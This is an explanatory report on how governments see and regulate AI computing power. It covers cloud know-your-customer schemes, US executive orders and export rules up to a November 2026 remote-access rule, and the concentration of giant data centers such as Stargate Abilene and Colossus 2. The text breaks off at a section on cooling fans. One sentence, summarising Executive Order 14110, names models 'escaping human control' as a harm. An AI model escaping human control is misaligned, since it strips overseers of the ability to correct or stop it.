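# Frontier AI Concentration, the Spread of Trailing Capability, and What Governments Can See of AI Computing

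## What does it mean for a government to see AI computing?

AI computing, or compute, is the processing that specialised chips do to build or run an AI model. Compute visibility is what a government can know about where those chips are, who uses them and what they run. In the 2020s several governments began to write rules that depend on this knowledge. Various rules and proposals call for developers to report very large training runs, owners to report large groups of chips, or cloud companies to check who their customers are. This approach appeals to officials because the most capable AI models are built at very large industrial sites, which are easier to watch than software. Some months later, though, models of similar ability are usually available for anyone to download and run on a small number of chips.

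### Training, inference and the units

A current AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Training uses large amounts of data to adjust those numbers until the network does its tasks well. Inference is running the finished model on new input, for instance to answer a question or write a program. Developers often change how a finished model behaves through further training, such as fine-tuning, which uses less computing than the original training.

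Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes far more hardware than running a copy of it (inference). *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts training at 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (graphics processors, the most common type of AI chip). A few GPUs can run one copy of the trained model. Popular services run a great many copies at once, so inference takes up most of the world's AI compute even though each user needs little of it.

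Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers it takes, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Because chips differ, their computing power is usually converted into that of one model, Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how that research group compiles its public database of AI data centers, calculates a site's H100-equivalents by dividing the combined peak speed of its chips in 8-bit arithmetic by that of one H100, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, the largest site in the database by this measure, has about 1.11 million H100-equivalents, although its chips are probably newer Nvidia models.

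Training requires many chips because a single chip would take far too long. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. One H100 chip at peak speed would need about 1,600 years to complete a run of that size. A hundred thousand would need about six days, though in practice the run would take longer because real runs fall well short of peak speed. The chips also have to exchange results constantly, so engineers connect them with fast networks into a cluster that works as a single machine. A data center is the building, or group of neighbouring buildings, that houses such clusters and their power supply and cooling.

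Training produces a file containing the model's weights. Barnett puts the size of the leading downloadable models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is open-weight. Anyone can then download it, run it on their own chips and modify it, and the developer has no way to recall it. The developer of a closed model keeps the file and sells access. Customers' requests go to chips that the developer controls, so it can cut off a customer.

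Google, Meta and Amazon own data centers large enough for frontier work, but most AI developers rent computing power, a service known as infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about two thirds of the IaaS market. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, saw this rental market as an opening for regulators. A cloud company can suspend a customer at any moment, whereas nobody can take back an exported chip or control what its buyer does with it. Cloud companies also already record how much each customer uses, for billing.

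### Why oversight starts from the chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) set out the fullest version of the case in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, compute, and people who know how to combine them. Data, algorithms and finished models are information, so others can easily copy them once they are published. Compute, by contrast, requires chips, which are physical objects that occupy a building and draw power, and whoever holds them can refuse to let others use them. Amazon's announced cluster of 20,000 H100s is modest by present standards, but by the paper's calculation it would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling.

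Chips can also be counted, and few firms can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the bottlenecks in production. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the finest circuits. A government that wanted to track every new AI chip would therefore have few factories to start from. Chips already sold are harder to track. The paper reports that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the roughly 20.2 million chips in the world to the companies that own them.

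Seeing AI computing is useful to a government because compute has so far had a large effect on what a model can do. Across many generations of models, performance has improved with training compute regularly enough for developers to plan around it. The companies with the most chips are therefore the most likely to produce the next dangerous capability, and a regulator who can identify them has a short list of firms to talk to. Sastry and colleagues caution that compute is a rough proxy. A specialised model, such as one trained on biological data, may be dangerous after a comparatively small training run.

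Sastry and colleagues expect governments to regulate harmful uses of AI, as the law does with most products, but think this will not be enough for the gravest risks. One copy of a model runs on so little hardware that nobody can reliably find every copy, and thieves could take the weights of a closed model and run it where no regulator looks. The damage may also bear no relation to the scale of use, since a single session could yield the design of a new pathogen. They therefore want governments to watch training, which needs a lot of hardware. The argument is awkward because it relies on use being hard to see, and Sastry and colleagues accept that oversight through compute works less well for small deployments, especially when the weights are freely available.

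### Site, customer and workload

Discussions of compute visibility often conflate three kinds of knowledge: how much computing capacity exists, who is using it, and what they are using it for. Outside observers can see a data center and roughly estimate how many chips it holds from the cooling equipment on its roof. The cloud provider's records show which customers rent those chips and when. Power use gives a hint about what a customer is running, but finding out exactly requires someone to inspect the work or ask the customer and trust the answer.

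One part of seeing AI computing is knowing that a data center exists, where it is and roughly how much computing it can do. Outsiders can learn a good deal of this. Epoch AI counts the cooling fans in satellite photographs to estimate how much heat a building can shed, then uses that to estimate its power supply and probable number of chips. It checks these estimates against permits for backup generators. A government can also order owners to report this information. But a builder could put a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, and knowing about a site isn't enough to determine which models its chips run.

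**The customer.** The owner and the user of the chips are often different companies. SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2 and uses them alongside its competitor Anthropic and the software company Cursor, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page. Overhead photographs would not reveal these users. Such deals are often secret, and they cross borders easily. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, because so many are available remotely. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, borrowed from money-laundering law, address this gap by requiring the provider to verify who is renting.

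A cloud provider can see part of a customer's **workload**, the computing job itself. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) judge in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers could probably work out from data they already hold whether a large job is training or inference, and how much compute it has used. Without access to the customer's code and data, they could not tell what data went into the training or whether the customer tested the model for dangerous abilities. An observer outside the building can tell even less. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling.

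A government can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. A ministry may have a list of every large data center in the country without knowing who rents them. It may also know from a provider's filings that a foreign company is a large customer without knowing which data center the company uses. When an AI company trains its own models on its own chips, no separate provider is involved, so nobody outside the company keeps a record of the use. Governments have mostly dealt with this by asking companies for the information. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on compute figures reported by the companies themselves, and that none had an independent technical means of checking them.

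### The assumption

Rules of this sort assume that AI work dangerous enough to matter needs compute that a government can see. If that is true, officials can leave small users alone and concentrate on a limited number of large sites and customers. Otherwise, the harm may come from outside the big data centers, even if officials have an accurate register of them.

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, breaks the assumption into two conditions. Advanced models must require large, monitored clusters to train, and any model trainable below the regulatory threshold must remain non-dangerous. He is writing about an international ban on training above a set size, which would be much stricter than any rule now in force, but a requirement to report large runs depends on the same two conditions. The first would fail if developers learned to spread one training run over many small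 clusters. Better algorithms threaten both because they reach a given ability with less compute.

Both conditions concern the making of models. A third, which proposals state less often, is that nobody should be able to do serious harm just by running an existing model on a modest amount of hardware. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes current compute governance as "a governance of training", and Egan and Heim deliberately left inference out of their customer-checking scheme. Barnett would also leave inference with today's models alone, because he does not consider them catastrophically dangerous. If someone trained a model that was, he writes, governments would have to monitor even the small clusters able to run it, and he doubts that they could.

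Whether the assumption holds depends on what counts as "dangerous enough to matter". Barnett is concerned with models that could lead to catastrophe, up to human extinction. A police force worried about extortion by hackers would set a much lower threshold, so the assumption might already be false for its purposes while still holding for his.

### Two trends that pull on it

Frontier AI computing is becoming concentrated in very large data centers. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Sites of this size are easier for governments to see because they need land, permits, substations and tens of billions of dollars, and few companies can attempt to build them.

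Meanwhile, trailing capability, meaning what frontier models could do some time ago, is spreading. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests of ability. Once an open-weight model matches an earlier frontier, people can run a model that capable on their own machines, without a cloud account or a building that would stand out in satellite images.

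Several questions follow for anyone who has to judge a rule about cloud customers or large clusters:

- Does the rule tell the government about sites, customers or workloads, and above what size?
- How much of the world's AI compute stands in places that outsiders can find?
- When officials know a site and its owner, how much more must they learn before they know who is working there and on what?
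- How long does a new capability stay out of reach of people with cheap hardware, and is the delay the same for every kind of ability?
- Do the growth of giant sites and the spread of older capabilities have a common cause, or could one stop while the other went on?
- Which harms require the best model of the day, and which could someone do with a model that is merely good enough?
- If oversight has to cover inference as well as training, where would it stop?

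## What do the rules on cloud customers and large clusters require?

The American rules and proposals on cloud customers and large clusters aim both to deny computing power to rival states, chiefly China, and to detect dangerous AI development by anyone, including American companies. To deny computing power to a rival, the government must decide which customers belong to it. A low size threshold suits this aim, because even a modest cluster helps a country short of chips. To detect dangerous development, the government needs reports about every developer, whatever its nationality, but the threshold can be high as long as the most capable models need the most computing.

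The main instruments since 2021 place their duties on different parties, among them cloud companies, AI developers and firms that export chips.

| Instrument | Who has the duty, and about whom | Trigger | Harm named | Status in early December 2026 | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984 (2021) | US cloud providers, about foreign customers | Opening an account | Hacking from rented servers | Still an instruction to the Commerce Department | Detection |
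| Egan and Heim's KYC proposal (2023) | Cloud providers, about their largest AI customers | A compute threshold, open to revision | Dangerous frontier models; gaps in export controls | A proposal only | Both |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | AI developers and cluster owners, about themselves | 10²⁶ FLOP; 10²³ for biological models; clusters of 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control | Revoked January 2025 | Detection |
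| Proposed cloud rule (January 2024) | US cloud providers and their foreign resellers, about foreign customers | Opening an account; training a large model | "Malicious cyber-enabled activity" | Never finalized under Biden; no sign of it in force since | Detection |
| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Exporters, about buyers in most of the world | Shipping advanced chips or closed model weights | Threats to US national security | Never enforced; rescinded November 2026 | Denial |
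| Remote Access Security Act | Cloud providers, about foreign users | For the Commerce Department to set | Military and intelligence use by rivals | Passed by the House only | Denial |
| Interim final rule on remote access (November 2026) | Exporters and data centers, about customers tied to China and other listed countries | Computing power above that of about 760 H100s | Weapons, espionage, cyberattacks, disinformation | In force | Denial |

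### From hackers' servers to AI training

Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that the US government require cloud companies to run know-your-customer schemes like those at banks. Government and industry would agree on a compute threshold high enough to exempt ordinary customers, and would revise it as the technology changed. Providers would verify the identity of customers above the threshold, keep records, and report any that looked risky. Egan and Heim wanted the scheme to give early warning of sudden advances by any developer and to close a gap in export controls that let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy.

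The US government already had the outline of such a scheme, intended to counter hacking. Foreign hackers rent American servers for a short time, attack American targets from them and move on before investigators can trace them. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, the day before his first term ended. It directed the Commerce Department to write regulations requiring American IaaS providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. It also let the department restrict accounts held by particular foreign persons or from particular countries. The order gave instructions only to the department, so cloud companies had no new duty until it wrote the regulations.

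President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, put duties on companies much sooner. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry. The order mainly concerned "dual-use foundation models", which are general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security or public safety, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or escaping human control. A company that was training such a model, or planned to, had to tell the government about the training, how it protected the weights and the results of its safety tests.

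Until the Commerce Department worked out a better technical definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³ FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Fifty H100s running at peak speed would reach the lower threshold in about 12 days, so a university laboratory could have come under the rule. The lower threshold fits Sastry and colleagues' caution about specialised models.

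A separate rule required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The rule applied to machines in one data center, linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a combined theoretical peak of at least 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. That is about 50,000 H100s, measured in 8-bit arithmetic. The owner did not have to name the people who rented the machines. The government got some information about workloads from the rule for developers.

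In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring these reports every quarter. It had not finalized the proposal when Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. Of all the instruments here, that order came closest to detecting dangerous development by anyone, because it applied to American companies training on their own chips as well as to those that rented chips.

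### The proposed rule of January 2024

Biden's order also extended the older plan for checking cloud customers. It told the Commerce Department to make American providers report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be useful for hacking. The department combined this requirement with the 2021 instructions in a single proposed rule, which it published on January 29, 2024.

Under the proposal, a provider would first establish whether a customer was foreign, and American customers would need no further checks. A foreign customer would have to give a name, an address, a means of payment, contact details and the internet addresses from which it would use the account. For a company, the provider would also have to identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The provider would verify the information, keep records, and certify to the department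 every year that its procedures were working. A provider that ran an approved programme to deter abuse of its services could apply for an exemption from the identity checks.

Many foreign customers buy American cloud services through a local reseller, so the American company may never deal with the final user. The department proposed that each provider make its foreign resellers check customers' identities. The provider would have to give the department a reseller's written procedures on request, and stop doing business with any reseller that did not follow them.

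The part about AI applied when a transaction with a foreign person could result in the training of a large model "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". The department's examples included finding software vulnerabilities, tricking people into giving up passwords, and controlling an attack remotely. A provider that knew of such a transaction would have 15 days to report it. The report would identify the customer and describe the training run, including an estimate of how many operations it would take.

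No provider can tell what a model will be able to do before it is trained, but a provider can probably measure the size of the training run. The department therefore planned to publish technical conditions as a proxy for dangerous abilities. Biden's order had already provisionally set these as a run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP on a cluster as large as those that owners had to report. Although the duty named hacking as the harm, in practice it would have applied to frontier-sized training of any kind, but not to a small model built specially for hacking.

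The proposal was a detection measure with a large gap, since it did not cover American customers. It also did not cover foreign developers that used their own chips or rented from a foreign cloud company with no American supplier. Unlike the later export rules, it applied to customers from allied countries as well as rival ones.

The department did not finalize the rule before Biden left office. In December 2024, The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) still listed the customer checks as a proposal that officials might update by the end of the year. Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 then removed the instruction behind the reports on AI training, although his own 2021 order remained. There is no sign that the identity checks have since come into force. In May 2026, Tan (2026) wrote in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling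 Cloud Compute* that the government had done little to restrict cloud access and that new legislation might require customer verification.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and conditional sales

On January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The rule was meant to manage how many advanced chips each country could obtain. It also controlled the export of model weights for the first time, but only those of certain advanced closed models.

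The rule sorted countries into three tiers, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. Close allies formed the top tier. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and "Country Group D:5", the export regulations' list of countries under a US arms embargo. The list then had 22 members, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Belarus. Every other country was in the middle tier and had a national quota of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), equivalent to about 50,000 high-end chips. A government that gave the US government certain assurances could double its quota.

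The export regulations measure a chip's computing power in TPP, which is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 15,832 TPP. A licence exception for small orders allowed a single customer to receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s (Faegre Drinker, 2025).

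Almost all of this was meant to deny access. One piece of guidance, also described by Faegre Drinker, came closer to detection. It warned cloud providers in the United States to look for signs of diversion when they trained an advanced model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company and then handed over the weights. A provider could act on this warning only if it knew who owned its customer and what the customer was doing.

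The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which left it unclear which older restrictions still applied. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the announcement gave exporters an opening to supply Chinese companies at sites outside China. About a year later, the Commerce Department said in guidance that it would enforce licence requirements for Chinese companies wherever they were. The guidance did not require data centers to stop using chips they had already received, and the number of those chips was unclear.

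Meanwhile the department had begun to consider sales of some advanced chips to China itself, with customer checks as a condition. A rule published on January 15 (Federal Register, 2026) requires the buyer in China to run rigorous know-your-customer procedures, so that nobody under sanctions or similar bans can use the chips remotely. The exporter must also give the department a list of remote users with ties to any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The American government learns about the users only from what the exporter and its Chinese customer report.

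### The bills in Congress

Under long-standing policy, renting out computing power does not count as an export. The Remote Access Security Act would change that by adding remote access to the activities that export law can control. The Commerce Department could then require licences for renting chips to particular foreign users, and impose civil or criminal penalties on companies that broke the rules. Cloud companies would have to check that their customers, and the people using the service through those customers, were either unrestricted or licensed.

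Tan says the bill is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips, whether in a third country, such as Malaysia, or in the United States. The Commerce Department could already restrict rentals abroad by attaching conditions to chip exports, although for years it chose not to. It has few tools to restrict rentals in the United States, because selling chips to a company that operates there is not an export. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* likewise emphasises that the bill would clarify the law on computing hosted in the United States.

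The text leaves the hardest choices to the department. The department could restrict only Chinese renters, but cloud companies would then have to identify those who use shell companies and disguised internet addresses. Or it could restrict all foreign renters, which would lose a lot of business and offend allies. Tan suggests limiting the strictest checks to companies already under sanctions and their affiliates, with audits when a renter passes a compute threshold.

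The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, after an earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. According to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, the bill still needed to pass the Senate and be signed by the president. Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons sponsored the Senate version. Another bill in this area, the Cloud Security Act, followed in June 2026.

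The remote access bill could also pass as part of the yearly defense bill, to which members of Congress often attach other security measures. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the defense bill for 2027 (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Congress had not yet settled the final text, including whether it would contain the remote access bill. The administration used an older law when it acted against cloud rental in November.

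### The rule in force since November 19, 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security released its new rule on November 16, 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on November 19, before the public had a chance to comment. Comments are open until January 19, 2027. The Commerce Department cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its authority for skipping the usual consultation, Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule instead of the bureau, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

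The bureau had advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the export regulations, and it confirmed that view in 2014. The law firm Wiley recounts this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) and concludes that the new rule narrows the old position without overturning it entirely. Cloud rental is still treated as a service, but a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data center that will rent enough of them to restricted customers.

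The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence when the supplier has "knowledge" that the chips are going to such a data center, anywhere abroad. In export law, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability, so a supplier gains nothing by avoiding the question. The relevant customers are companies that are headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent company is. The test is where the customer is headquartered, although Johnson describes the restriction as one on data centers in embargoed countries. Supplying a data center in Norway requires a licence if the data center rents enough chips to a company headquartered in Shanghai.

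The threshold for "significant" is 12 million TPP, added up over all the chips concerned. That is about 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, or fewer of any newer chip. Colossus 2 has more than a thousand times as much computing power as the threshold. A cluster at the threshold would need over two years at peak speed to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in Biden's order. It could fine-tune a large existing model much sooner, or run copies of one for many users.

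An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several linked data centers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the count covers "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked so that they share resources and balance work as a unified whole. By that definition, 500 H100s at each of two linked sites would count as 1,000 and require a licence, while the same chips at two unconnected sites would not. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on both the threshold and the method for counting chips across sites.

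**What a data center must find out.** The rule requires data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. For example, if a Malaysian operator rents 1,000 H100s to a Singaporean company that belongs to a group headquartered in Shenzhen, the rental is above the threshold and needs a licence. The rule also covers indirect access and access provided "for" a listed company, so the operator must also ask whether its customer is renting the chips to someone else.

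The operator then has to work out how much computing power reaches such customers, at that site and at any site linked to it, and keep this figure up to date after the chips arrive. If the data center had no such customers at first and later takes one on above the threshold, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a licence, even if they had no part in the original sale. The rule still covers chips that have been built into a foreign-made server.

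Few of these questions concern the customer's work. An operator doesn't need to know which model a customer is training, how many FLOP the training will take, or whether anyone has tested the result. The work does matter for one exemption, which covers commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or posts to show people online. The bureau judged that these do not pose the same threat. To rely on the exemption, someone has to establish that the chips are running such a system, and Heim, Fist and colleagues' findings suggest that a provider would struggle to confirm this without the customer's help.

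A data center that was already serving listed companies above the threshold has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. If it continues without one, it may "face future export restrictions", presumably on its supply of new chips. The bureau will consider applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were lawful can be contested, which could matter to operators who believed the 2009 advice protected them.

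Under the second part of the rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. The bureau considers these countries to have a higher than normal risk of diversion, in which someone ships chips on to a place they are not supposed to reach. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system.

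Chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement, provided that the exporter reports the shipments. The reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping a data center in Johor without applying for licences, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. The exemption covers only the five-country requirement, so an American company that rents enough of those chips to a Chinese customer still comes under the other part of the rule.

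The new licence requirement applies to overseas data centers. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia appears to remain outside it, because selling chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export. Tan argued in May that foreign and domestic rentals should be restricted at the same time, because restricting only foreign rentals would encourage Chinese firms to rent in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would still be needed to cover domestic rentals.

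### Which aim the rules now serve

The bureau said the November rule would bring remote access into line with the existing limits on physical shipments. The text lists harms that anyone might cause, including weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, attacks on computer systems and "weaponized disinformation". It covers running models as well as training them, which makes it broader than the 2023 order or the 2024 proposal. But whether it applies depends on the customer's nationality. If a Chinese company rents 800 H100s abroad to run a chatbot for a bank, the rental requires a licence. If a French or American company rents a hundred times as many to train a model that is good at hacking, the rule on remote access does not apply.

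The threshold is also about 67 times lower than the one for reporting clusters under Executive Order 14110. It would be much too low to warn of frontier training, because clusters of 760 H100s are now common and most do ordinary commercial work. It makes more sense as a limit on what a rival can accumulate. Tan gives the example of INF Tech, a Shanghai company that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Indonesia. He judges that number sufficient to fine-tune frontier models but far too small to train new ones. Those chips would total three times the threshold even if they were only as fast as H100s.

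Denying access does give the bureau some information. A licence application describes a data center, a customer and the amount of computing power involved, and the monthly reports describe American companies' purchases in five countries. But the information covers only the people the rule is meant to stop, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason not to apply. The bureau may also have trouble checking what it receives. Tan cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, that enforcing controls on physical chips was already straining the bureau.

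The aims of denial and detection can conflict. While Chinese developers rent from American cloud companies, US intelligence agencies may be able to learn what they are doing, because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the government to collect information from those companies about foreigners abroad. A developer who loses access may turn to Chinese chips in a Chinese data center, where no American provider keeps the records. Tan considers it an open question whether the intelligence justifies supplying the compute. He also thinks that Chinese firms prefer to rent in third countries because Washington can watch them more easily in the United States. If so, the route that the November rule leaves open is the one where American officials can see most. The Remote Access Security Act would allow the government to close that route, which would help with denial but make detection somewhat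 harder.

No federal instrument in the table still requires a report of a dangerous training run by a developer in the United States or an allied country. The EU's AI Act still makes developers notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the old American threshold, but it places no comparable duty on the cloud companies that rent out the chips.

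## How concentrated and how visible are the largest AI data centers?

A reporting rule with a size threshold works best when most large computing is in a few places that officials can find. Epoch AI's database now covers 99 large AI data centers. Company announcements are less reliable, because firms advertise capacity years before it exists and mix two measures of power. IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw, and facility power also includes cooling and other overheads, which usually add 20 to 50%.

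### Stargate

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced Stargate in January 2025 with the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. They planned to spend $500 billion on data centers with a total capacity of 10 gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts (MW), could supply about a million American homes. In July 2025 OpenAI and Oracle agreed to invest more than $300 billion in 4.5 GW of new capacity, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture*. The partners named five more sites that September. Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025) reported at the time that the first site, in Abilene, Texas, was operational and could deliver 5.5 GW. But Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which tracks the site building by building, lists one building running that week,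 with about 0.1 GW of IT power.

By April 2026, work had begun at seven American Stargate sites, but only Abilene had any chips running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated the sites' planned facility power at more than 9 GW, enough for 20 million H100-equivalents, or roughly the world's total AI computing power at the end of 2025.

Abilene has eight buildings, each with about 103 MW of IT power and 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Oracle, which owns the chips, said on September 10, 2026 that it had delivered six of the buildings to OpenAI, or 618 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the last two started running around November 1, which would bring the site to 824 MW and 1.02 million H100-equivalents. Epoch extrapolated that date from the time an earlier building took, and the latest high-resolution photograph is from July. OpenAI had planned to expand the campus to 2.1 GW but dropped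 the idea, and Microsoft is now involved in a 900 MW site next door.

In Shackelford County, 20 km away, the developer Vantage is constructing ten buildings on 1,200 acres. It plans 1.4 GW of IT power, or about 2 GW for the whole facility, by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* recorded no computing equipment running there in July 2026. Vantage expected to hand over the first building late that year, and a tenant must then install and test its chips.

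The largest planned Stargate site in the United States is in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, at 2.2 GW of facility power. Sites of 1.2 to 1.4 GW are also under construction in Milam County, Texas; Port Washington, Wisconsin; and Saline Township, Michigan. A site in Lordstown, Ohio, is mainly a server factory and will probably have no more than 0.3 GW of computing. The Emirati company G42 is building a Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates.

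If all eight buildings at Abilene are running, they account for roughly an eighth of the American total. The rest depends on financing, equipment and local politics. Lordstown has banned further data centers. In Texas, governor-elect Gina Hinojosa promised during her campaign to pause all data center permits, but *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026) reports her saying that she cannot stop projects that already have permits. OpenAI was discussing after the November elections whether to revise its expected capacity for 2027, according to *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (Radar Digital, 2026).

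### The other giant sites

Several companies are building on the same scale. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of each site's current and planned capacity. The planned figures come mostly from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

| Site | Owner of the chips | IT power now | H100-equivalents now | Planned IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
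| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | Complete |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | – |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | – |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | – | About 450,000 (May 2026) | 2,263 MW in 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle | None | None | 1,750 MW in 2028 |
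| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | None | None | 1,632 MW in 2028 |
| Stargate Shackelford, Texas | Oracle | None | None | 1,400 MW in 2028 |

Colossus 2 has grown by about a third since August, when Epoch AI put it at 1.11 million H100-equivalents. New Carlisle has a larger electricity supply than Abilene but less computing power, because Amazon fills it with its own Trainium chips, which do fewer operations per watt than Nvidia's latest chips. Ranking sites by electricity supply would therefore give a government a slightly different list from ranking them by computing power.

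Since August 2024, five companies have held the record for the most computing power at one site: Google, SpaceXAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The record rose from about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to about 760,000 in May 2026. Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to the ten record-setting points up to June 2026 and estimated that the record grew 3.3 times a year, doubling every seven months. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on ten uncertain points. When the researchers varied the data at random within its likely errors, most results fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, or a doubling every five to ten months.

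The record for electrical power has grown more slowly than the record for computing power because each new generation of chips does more computing per watt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated in September 2026 that the electrical power record was doubling every ten months. Growth in computing power may also pause. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to exceed Colossus 2 by a large margin before the second half of 2027. It then expected growth to return to the trend as Hyperion and a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, came into use.

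### How much of the world's compute is in these sites?

AI computing is highly concentrated by country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which compiled public data on more than 500 machines from 2019 to 2025, found that the United States had about 75% of their combined performance and China about 15%.

Ownership of AI computing power is also concentrated, at least at the large sites. Epoch AI's database listed sites with an estimated 5.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of March 2026, and Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceXAI owned about 3.9 million of them, or three quarters. But the database then covered only 26% of the world's AI computing power, and the researchers had looked for the biggest sites first, so the five companies' share of the world total could be higher or lower.

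Individual sites hold much less. The five largest now running have 28% of the IT power in the database, which by December 3, 2026 covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing power. If those five get about as much computing per megawatt as the other sites in the database, they hold around 13% of the world total. The coverage estimate ranges from 30 to 79%, so their share might be anywhere from 8 to 22%. An official could learn a lot about the industry by questioning five companies, but would miss most of the world's AI chips by watching only the five largest sites.

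### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI's estimates rely on cooling equipment because nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat.

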